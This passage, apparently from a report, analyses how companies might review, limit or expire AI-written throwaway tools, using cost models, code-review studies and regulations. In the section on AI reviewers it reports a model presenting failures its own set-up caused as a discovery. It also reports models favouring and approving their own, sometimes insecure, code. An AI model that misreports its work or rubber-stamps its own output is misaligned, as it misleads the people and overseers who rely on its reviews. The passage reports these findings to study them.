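Reviewing a tool only when its use changes can also miss problems caused by new data. The finance team used the refund script's total in the same way from the day it linked the forecast to it, but the data changed in the twelfth month. A reviewer who examined the script when finance linked to it would have found only US dollars in the files, though knowing that the forecast guided spending might have prompted more questions about what could go wrong. A company that adopts this policy therefore needs to treat new kinds of input as a reason for review, as well as new users and purposes.

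### Comparing the two with invented numbers

We can compare these policies using the earlier calculation, in which a script had a 20% chance of a serious defect and a reviewer had a 60% chance of finding it. The script had a 2% chance of ending up in a role where the defect would cost $50,000; otherwise it would cost $50. Reviewing the script at creation was worth about $126 and cost $60, a net benefit of about $66 per script.

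Suppose a review on a change of use costs $300, or five hours at the same hourly rate, because the reviewer has to work out what the tool does and who relies on it. For a tool that has become critical, the review prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $6,000. After the cost of the review, that leaves $5,700. Only 2% of tools reach this point, so the benefit is $114 for every tool made, provided the company notices every change. If it notices a change with probability n, the benefit is

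$114 × n.

This exceeds $66 when n is above about 0.58, so with these numbers, a company that notices at least six in ten of its newly critical tools does better by waiting.

The comparison assumes that early and late reviewers are equally good at finding defects, that the late review happens before any of the large loss occurs, and that noticing a change takes no effort and never produces a false alarm. Each assumption is doubtful, and the result is sensitive to most of them.

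| Change to the invented numbers | Early review, per tool | Late review, per tool | Late review wins if n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $66 | $114 × n | 0.58 |
| 1% of tools become critical | $6 | $57 × n | 0.10 |
| 5% of tools become critical | $246 | $285 × n | 0.86 |
| The early reviewer finds one defect in five | −$18 | $114 × n | 0 |
| A late review costs $1,000 | $66 | $100 × n | 0.66 |
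| Half the large loss occurs before the late review | $66 | $54 × n | Never wins |
| The company also reviews 5% of minor tools by mistake | $66 | $114 × n − $14 | 0.70 |
| An early review costs $6 | $120 | $114 × n | Never wins |

The case for reviewing every tool at creation gets stronger as a larger share of tools becomes critical. If more than about 18% of tools became critical, early review would be the better choice even if the company noticed every change of use. But early review costs more than it saves if the defects that matter are ones a reviewer can't foresee at creation, like the refund script's currency error.

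False alarms matter because there are so many minor tools. The hypothetical link check in the previous section found 70% of critical tools and flagged 5% of the others. At those rates, late review would net about $65 per tool, almost the same as early review. Running the check once a quarter would help because most short-lived tools would disappear before they could be flagged, but a critical tool could go unnoticed for up to three months.

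Early review also needs a much larger budget. It costs $60,000 for 1,000 tools, while late review of the 20 that become critical costs at most $6,000 if there are no false alarms. A department that can't spare $60,000 of staff time might reasonably choose late review even if n is only 0.4, because a policy its staff have no time to follow would bring no benefit.

A company can also review tools both at creation and on a change of use. An early review that finds 60% of defects cuts the chance that a tool still has one from 20% to 8%. A late review then prevents an average loss of 0.08 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $2,400, which comes to $42 × n per tool after costs. Doing both is therefore worth $66 + $42 × n, which is more than the $114 × n from late review alone unless the company notices more than about 92% of changes. This probably overstates the value of doing both, because it assumes that the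 second review has the same 60% chance of finding a defect that the first one missed, and defects that survive one review are often harder to find.

### Continuous review by AI

The last row of the table shows why AI reviewers could change the comparison. If an early review costs less than about $12 and works as well as a colleague's, it beats late human review outright. AI reviews can already be that cheap, and they are fast. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found that an AI reviewer typically responded within a few minutes of an AI agent proposing a change.

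Under a policy of continuous review, an AI system checks each tool when somebody makes it and keeps checking as its code, data and users change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers entirely. Part of its evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems in public software projects. An early GPT-4 system resolved about 1.7% of the tasks, and by late 2025 the best agents resolved more than 70%. These results show that agents can fix a fault once somebody has described it, but a reviewer has to find faults without a description.

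#### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested AI reviewers on proposed changes containing known bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, at a cost of $2.97. The best result in February was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were found only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second, so it caught most of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed. Its 71.9% can't be fairly compared with the human reviewers' 50%, because the 50% follows from how the researchers built the test.

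Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, reported much weaker results. They asked agents to search 20 whole projects for bugs, then compared the findings with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed over 18 months. Every agent found less than 21% of those bugs, and less than 9% of the agents' findings were among them. Yet human and AI judges considered 85% of the agents' findings valid. Most of the findings were apparently real faults that maintainers hadn't noticed or hadn't thought worth fixing.

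Much of the gap probably exists because searching a whole project is far harder than checking one change. A throwaway script is closer in size to a single change, so 71.9% is the more relevant figure. But both tests count only bugs that somebody eventually found, so they leave out the latent errors that matter most in throwaway tools.

In the invented example, an early AI review that cost $3 and matched the colleague's 60% detection rate would net about $123 per tool. With a detection rate of only 20%, it would still net about $39. So a cheap first check seems worth having, whatever else a company does.

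The price of the review doesn't include the time people spend reading it. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that review agents told to find every hidden issue can bury useful comments among spurious ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI models frequently judge that correct code fails its requirements. Ten minutes spent on the comments would add $10 to each review, enough to eliminate its advantage over late human review with perfect noticing in the invented example. An office worker who can't read code may not be able to tell the good comments from the bad ones, and might ask the assistant to act on them all, including those that would break working code.

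#### Errors that the author and reviewer share

An AI reviewer may miss an error for the same reason that the AI author made it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 248,641 AI-written changes on GitHub that received an AI review, about 9% of all the changes they could attribute to an agent. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. Three of the four products that often filled both roles left more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products' changes. That doesn't support the idea that they simply approve their own work, but the changes may have differed in size and difficulty, and the researchers didn't measure whether the comments were correct.

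Other experiments have found that models favour their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten models rated code as more correct when the researchers presented it as the model's own, and they approved insecure changes more often. The effect on approvals was strongest when the code appeared earlier in the same conversation, which suggests that the review should at least take place in a new conversation. Those models are now fairly old, but Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more so.

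If a colleague corrects an AI-written script by hand and the AI that wrote it reviews the change, it might prefer its own version and recommend undoing the correction. This preference is different from failing to see a bug in its own work, though.

Using a different model to review the code may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Opus, reviewing them in a new conversation, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, from another company, found 64. Together the two models found 85, while two reviews by Opus found 64.

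These figures also give a rough measure of how much the two reviewers had in common. Song's reviewers caught 37% and 43% of the errors. If catching an error had been a matter of chance, and one reviewer's success had told nothing about the other's, together they would have caught

0.37 + 0.43 − 0.37 × 0.43,

or about 64%, which is 96 errors. They caught 11 fewer than that. Some errors may simply have been hard for any reviewer, so shared training isn't the only possible explanation.

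The mixed pair's gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well. The study was also small and used only Korean material. It relied on a program to identify which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked the results by hand. Paina and colleagues saw agents based on different models find similar kinds of bugs, which would limit the value of adding a second model.

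*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that adding more AI reviewers can't solve the problem, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. Its remedy is a fixed standard of correctness from outside the models, such as a written specification that a program can check. Throwaway tools rarely have one. For the refund script, a refund total in US dollars that another team had calculated separately would have served as the standard, and comparing it with the script's total each month wouldn't have required AI.

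#### What the reviewer can't see

An AI reviewer that reads only the code will find little wrong with the refund script. To see the danger, the reviewer would have to know that the column can contain two currencies and that a cash forecast uses the total.

Song's results suggest that AI reviewers often miss errors in which code or text fails to allow for its circumstances. In a new conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 13% of these errors, compared with 48% of the planted factual errors. GPT-5.4 caught 26% and 58%, respectively. Giving GPT-5.4 the original request barely changed its overall score. When a throwaway tool's use has changed, the original request might even mislead the reviewer, since the analyst had asked for a figure for one meeting.

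The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar limit in AI systems that grade other systems' work. One AI-made image of a 3D model was fake, and a grader could catch it only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes. A grader that can't reliably use the software won't do that. Similarly, a reviewer of the refund script would need to open the week's files and trace the total into the forecast.

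An AI reviewer can have all the data and still misread it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra had all the results but reported the failures as an important discovery about the models, when its own set-up had caused them. An AI reviewer could similarly mistake a jump in the refund total caused by an error in the tool for a real rise in refunds. Newer models still fall short on Epoch's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

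#### How often to check

Checking a tool every week at $3 a check costs $156 a year, more than twice as much as an hour of a colleague's time. If a company checks 1,000 tools every week and 2% of the checks raise a false alarm, its staff will have 20 false alarms a week to deal with, and they may well start ignoring the real ones.

Reviewing unchanged code again also seems to add little. Having Claude Opus 4.6 review its work a second time in the same conversation scored lowest of the ten arrangements that Song compared. It would be more sensible to run a check only when the code, the data or the list of dependants changes, which amounts to review on a change of use with a cheaper reviewer. The company still has to know that the tool exists, since an AI reviewer can't check a script it has no access to.

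AI review could still be valuable for following up vague signals, such as a new file format or a second user. A person may not think such a signal is worth five hours of work, but an AI could investigate it first for $3 and pass only the worrying cases to a person. That would reduce the cost of false alarms, the main reason such broad signals were impractical.

### Rules that already tie duties to use

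Some organisations already have rules that require more checking when a tool is put to a more important use, so review on a change of use is workable. However, most of these rules would not have applied to the refund script.

#### Production readiness reviews

At Google, specialists called site reliability engineers keep important services running. Before taking over a service, they carry out a production readiness review. According to Google's book on reliability engineering, they examine what the service depends on, how its developers monitor it, how much traffic it can handle, how changes are released and what happens in an emergency. The engineers take responsibility for the service only after the developers have fixed the problems and the engineers have learned how it works.

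This promotion has a natural trigger, because developers want the specialists' help and have to ask for it. The finance team didn't have to ask the analyst for anything, because the only thing it wanted was a number that was already in a shared spreadsheet. Google also found that a review just before the handover can come too late to change a poor design easily, so its engineers began getting involved with some services much earlier.

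#### Bank rules on models

Bank regulators have dealt with drift for longer than most, because banks reuse financial models for purposes their makers didn't plan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it combines elements of all three policies:

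- Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they limit its use or watch it more closely.
- When a bank extends a model to a new use, it considers analysing that use afresh and reviews whether its existing controls are enough.
- Banks monitor whether models still work as products, clients and markets change. Selling in a new country would be such a change.

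The guidance bases the amount of oversight on a model's **materiality**, which depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it. A bank may oversee a minor model lightly, but it should still identify the model and watch for conditions under which its use could become material, a change much like drift.

However, the guidance defines a model by its method: a model applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A bank's own refund script would fall outside the definition even if a billion-dollar decision relied on it, because the degree of reliance matters only for tools that meet the definition.

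The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these technologies are new and changing quickly, but they told banks to govern excluded tools through their own risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such AI. The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

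In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for banks' models, in effect since May 2024, go somewhat further. They ask banks to consider applying similar controls to rule-based calculations that don't count as models but are complex and materially affect business decisions. This might cover a long spreadsheet macro but probably not a script that adds up one column, because the script isn't complex. Yet a very simple calculation can still be critical, as the earlier example of a bank with billion-euro transactions showed.

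A bank can be fined partly for how it uses spreadsheets without breaking any rule specific to spreadsheets. Croll cites a British regulator that fined Credit Suisse's UK operation £5.6 million for breaching several general principles. The regulator complained, among other things, that the bank's system for recording certain complex trades relied too much on large spreadsheets, which made the trades hard to supervise.

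#### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the **provider** of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, and fewer on the **deployer**, an organisation that uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage their risks, document them, arrange for human oversight and have their compliance assessed before release. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

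A system's category depends largely on its **intended purpose**, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Article 25 treats a deployer as the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, although it generally has to cooperate and share the necessary information. It doesn't have to hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

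Suppose a manager who has been using a general-purpose AI assistant to tidy up meeting notes starts using it to rank job applicants. The software is the same, but selecting applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the manager's company could have taken on a provider's duties. The change of use triggers those duties, but the law doesn't help the company notice the change, which the manager may have made with one message and without telling anyone.

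An ordinary script written by an AI assistant may not be an AI system under the Act. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or a decision. The refund script infers nothing, because it follows the same fixed steps every Monday. Having an AI assistant define those steps doesn't make the script capable of inference. The script arguably falls outside the exclusion in the Act's introductory text for systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", but it would still have to meet the main definition.

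The same manager could therefore ask the assistant for a script that gives each applicant two points per year of experience and one per qualification, then rejects everyone who scores below ten. The script probably wouldn't be an AI system, so Article 25 wouldn't apply to it, although discrimination and data protection laws still could. An applicant whose experience the script misread would lose the job whether or not Article 25 applied.

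## Limiting what an unreviewed tool can do and how long it lasts

A company can let people make tools freely, without reviewing them for errors, and limit the damage an error could do by restricting what a tool can reach, who can rely on it and how long it runs. In the earlier invented example, a script had a 20% chance of a serious defect and a 2% chance of ending up in a role where the defect would cost $50,000. A limit that kept half of those scripts out of such roles would save an average of 0.2 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $100, for every script made.

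The limit would also apply to the 98% of scripts that would never have caused much trouble. If scripts are worth an average of $200 each to their makers, a limit that makes more than half of them useless costs more than it saves.

### Restricting data and permissions

*Single-Use Software* recommends limiting which passwords, networks and data are available to scripts that people write, run and delete on their own computers. These scripts never reach a shared project's automatic checks.

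Adobe's *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem*, a guest post by a maker of software plugins, ranks AI-written tools by what they can access. The safest run offline in a **sandbox**, an environment sealed off from other programs and files, with no real company data. Tools that can open a computer's files or use the internet freely are riskier, and the riskiest handle passwords, payments or sensitive customer data. The ranking is one developer's opinion. The post also cites security researchers who found more than 5,000 AI-built web apps with no meaningful security. About 40% of them exposed sensitive information such as medical records, which they couldn't have done without access to real data.

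YouTube builds similar limits into its prototypes. *Why AI apps fail in production (And how Google solved it)* (Wong, 2026) describes templates that connect each prototype to a proxy server, which lets the prototype read approved data about videos, playlists and channels but not change anything. Developers can also add an experimental feature to the live website through a browser extension, which keeps the feature separate from YouTube's production code. Several prototypes reached user studies within weeks, whereas vetting an idea used to take several quarters. Wong works for Google, which sells some of the AI tools involved, and doesn't report how many accidents the limits prevented.

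Sample data would have made the refund script useless, because the manager wanted last month's actual total. Read-only access to the real files would have been enough, since the script only read them, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss, which happened because people trusted a wrong number from the script. Permissions protect well against scripts that delete or leak data, but poorly against wrong answers.

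Limiting where the script could write might have helped more. If the script could save its total only in the analyst's own folder, the colleague would have had to ask for permission before it could update a shared spreadsheet, and somebody could then have decided whether others should rely on it. But any script the colleague ran could edit the spreadsheet because the colleague could. To enforce the limit, the company would need to give each tool its own account, which could easily take longer than making the tool. Even then, the colleague could have typed in the total by hand.

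The maker can also design a tool to stop when its data no longer looks the way it did at the start. A blog post from the software consultancy Atomic Object recommends a few checks and a simple log even in disposable code. It describes a tool built in half a day that three departments were using daily within three weeks, and its output went into revenue reports. The log showed where the tool was failing, so the consultants could fix it within hours. The post names no client and introduces the story with "Picture this", so it may be partly invented.

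If the website's file had a column for the customer's country, the refund script could have revealed the currency error by stopping at the first customer outside the United States. A log of how many rows the script had processed wouldn't have revealed it. An assistant could add the country check in a minute if somebody thought to ask for it. A stricter check that stopped the script at anything unfamiliar would require less foresight, but it would also stop the script whenever the retailer opened a new shop.

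### Expiry dates

A script with an expiry date stops on that date unless a named owner renews it. A company can enforce this without changing the script by giving it an access key that expires after, say, three months.

Renewals take time. The department in the section on survival had 520 long-lived tools in use after two years. Renewing each of them four times a year would mean 2,080 renewals, or about 173 hours a year at five minutes each. The 95 tools that the department drops every week would simply lapse.

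Many owners would probably renew a tool out of habit. If the only question on the form were whether anyone still needed the refund script, the correct answer would always have been yes. A better form would include questions about who uses the total now and what would happen if it were wrong, but the colleague who scheduled the script may not have known about the finance team's link. Requiring the owner to be a current employee might have worked better, because if the company's records still listed the analyst as the owner, nobody could have approved the first renewal after the ninth month.

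The script might then have stopped on the morning the cash forecast was due. Expiry is most disruptive for the tools people depend on. Warning users in advance and avoiding expiry dates at month-end would help. There is also a risk, as in a scream test, that nobody would notice the script had stopped, because the forecast would keep using the last total. It would be safer for the total to expire too, with the spreadsheet showing an error unless the script had updated it within the past eight days.

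Some companies remove working systems on a schedule. *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, a 2026 post by Majors on charity.wtf, describes how Honeycomb automatically shuts down its oldest Kafka machine every Tuesday. Kafka is software that passes streams of data between programs. Majors says these shutdowns are why the company trusts its process for starting a replacement. Honeycomb can do this safely because the replacement process is repeatable and the data can be regenerated. The retailer had no such process for replacing the refund script.

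Companies that rent cloud computers and storage can also run programs that find idle resources, warn the owner and delete whatever nobody claims. This saves money but would miss most critical tools, because they are rarely idle. It would have deleted the analyst's unused original and left the scheduled copy running. Microsoft asks every six months who still uses each machine, which is closer to a renewal rule because it includes busy machines. These examples come from professionally managed computers, and the argument for expiry dates on office scripts is still mostly reasoning and opinion.

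### Owners, labels and rough interfaces

Renewal works only if a tool has an owner. *Single-Use Software* gives four rules for when a script should stop being treated as a throwaway:

- The third time somebody wants to run it, it needs a name, an owner and a place in a shared project.
- When a second person uses it, it needs written instructions.
- When it stores data that anything else reads, it is no longer disposable.
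- When it runs on a schedule, it needs monitoring and someone to call if it fails.

The refund script would have met the first rule within weeks and the other three before the analyst left. But these rules are one engineer's advice, and they would have had no effect unless the analyst or the colleague had known and followed them.

A label can warn people who don't know the rules. The label on the refund script might read, "Made by an AI assistant for one meeting. Not reviewed. Assumes US dollars." Unlike a category such as "personal" or "critical", "not reviewed" stays true until someone reviews the tool. The note about dollars is probably the most useful part, because the people planning the Canadian launch could have searched for it.

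A label has to be where the people who rely on the tool will see it. The finance team never opened the script, so a comment in its code would not have helped them. A warning beside the total might have made them hesitate when they created the link, but the link would have copied only the number, so later readers of the forecast would not have seen the warning. People may also stop noticing labels if nearly every small tool is AI-made and unreviewed.

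A deliberately rough interface has a similar purpose. The maker leaves out the logo and polished charts so that nobody mistakes the tool for a finished product. This might work, since Anthropic has suggested that finished-looking output may discourage questions, but its study didn't test rough designs. The refund script, however, had no interface, and its total looked like any other number in a spreadsheet. When a tool does have an interface, an assistant can tidy it up as soon as a user complains.

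Another approach is to restrict what dependants may use. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) describes how IBM did this while developing OS/360, a large operating system. Each programmer had a "playpen" where they could do anything with their own programs. When a program was ready to become part of a larger system, the programmer gave a copy to that system's manager and could no longer change the copy without permission. The team later moved finished versions to a separate area, where it fixed only crippling bugs. Brooks considered this one of the best-run parts of the project.

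An office could adopt a simple version by requiring official forecasts to use only files from an approved folder. The finance team would then have had to ask for approval of the refund total before linking to it. This rule helps because it applies to the people who would lose most from a wrong number, rather than to the analyst, who had little to lose. It would still fail if the finance team hurriedly copied the total by hand, or if whoever managed the folder approved everything.

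### The case for disposable software

Some people think it is better not to keep small tools at all. In *Single-Use Software*, an engineer describes having an AI agent write a fifty-line script to compare two data files, running it once and deleting it, all in ninety seconds. Finding and learning an existing tool would normally have taken about twenty minutes. A deleted script needs no maintenance, and nobody can come to depend on it, but its effects remain. For example, it may have sent emails or added database records that other systems later trust.

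*Disposable Software* (Acharya, 2025) makes a similar case for small personal apps that were not worth building when software was expensive. Acharya, who writes for an investment firm, made a maths game that lets the family's children earn screen time and an app for sharing pictures of their cat, and little would be lost if either stopped working.

The engineer Chad Fowler, in *Regenerative Software* (2025), extends the argument to systems that have to last. Because AI makes code easy to produce, Fowler would preserve a system's interfaces, its expected behaviour and the tests that define correct results, and replace the code instead of repairing it. Majors quotes Fowler's "deletion test", in which you imagine deleting all of a system's code. People who find this alarming usually don't know exactly what the system has to do. The refund script would have failed this test by the ninth month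 because nobody had written down what the finance team needed from it, even though an assistant could have rewritten the code in a minute.

Wong reports that Google's advice is to "embrace throw-away code". When a YouTube prototype succeeds, developers discard its AI-written code and write a new version for production, using the prototype as a guide. Wong thinks trying to clean up the prototype instead is a trap. YouTube's read-only limits make the advice easier to follow, because a prototype that can't change YouTube's data can't do everything a finished product must. The refund script, by contrast, already did its whole job, so nobody had a reason to write a better one.

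### Brooks on throwing one away

Brooks gave similar advice in 1975. He argued that the first version of a new kind of system is usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use, so its builders will have to replace it whether or not they planned to. Chemical engineers expect this and test a process in a small pilot plant first. They might try a new way of desalting water at 10,000 gallons a day before building a plant for two million. Brooks told software managers to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". They could still deliver the first version to customers to gain time, but users would be miserable, the builders would be distracted and the system would get a bad reputation.

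In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years* (1995), Brooks called this advice wrong because it was "too simplistic". He had assumed that a team builds an entire system before anyone tries it, and so discovers the worst problems only after building all of it. He now preferred to grow a system gradually. The team starts with a skeleton that runs but does nothing, then adds one function at a time and repeats the old tests after each addition, so users can try the system early.

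AI assistants weaken Brooks's objection to throwing away the first version. If a small tool takes ten minutes to make, people can try it the same day and discard it with very little waste. Growing a tool gradually also has a risk in an office, because people are likely to come to depend on a tool that always works and keeps becoming more useful. The teams Brooks had in mind would test the system each time they changed it. Testing after each change wouldn't have helped with the refund script, because nobody changed its code.

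### What regeneration loses

In *The Flawed Ephemeral Software Hypothesis*, Kirsch (2026) accepts that AI makes one-off scripts and prototypes easier to produce. He argues that important, regularly used systems still aren't disposable, because the hard part of building them is discovering what they should do in messy real situations, and writing code faster doesn't remove that work.

Some of what people discover exists only in the code. Treude imagines a payment service whose developers added a safeguard after a failure but didn't document it or write a test for it. AI agents later rebuild the service from its written requirements, and the new version passes every test but lacks the safeguard. Small scripts can lose fixes in the same way. *Single-Use Software* points out that if five engineers each generate their own script for a task and correct its mistakes, a sixth engineer's new script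 will contain none of those corrections.

Fully documenting code can take more space than the code. Treude describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times from records of its purpose, past decisions and expected behaviour. All three versions passed the module's 37 tests, but the records, including the test code, came to 805 lines. That could be worthwhile for a module in a shared library, but hardly anyone would write that much about a script made for one meeting.

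The new code can also pass its tests and still behave differently in some way that matters to a dependant. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) sees checking the result as the main difficulty, because an AI system can produce different code each time it gets the same request. Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of changing something that a dependant relies on. A company that regenerates a tool every week for a year then has a

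1 − 0.98⁵²,

or 65%, chance of at least one such change. With the refund script, moving the total to another cell would be enough.

Fowler (2026), in *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code*, proposes asking of each feature whether anyone would mind if it came out differently in a newly generated version of the system. Any feature that people would mind losing should become a written rule, preferably one a program can check. Fowler admits that this works only while somebody still understands the system. With the refund script, the analyst could have answered the question for the calculation, but only the finance team could have said that the cell's position mattered.

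Regenerating the refund script every month might still have exposed the currency error. In the twelfth month, an assistant looking at the files for the first time might have noticed the Canadian refunds and asked about them, while the old script kept adding up the amounts. Regeneration could also have introduced new errors. One month's script might count refunds by request date and the next by payment date, so the totals wouldn't be comparable. To guard against this, the retailer could keep one old month's files and their correct total, and test every new script on them. That test wouldn't have caught the currency error, because all the old refunds were in US dollars.
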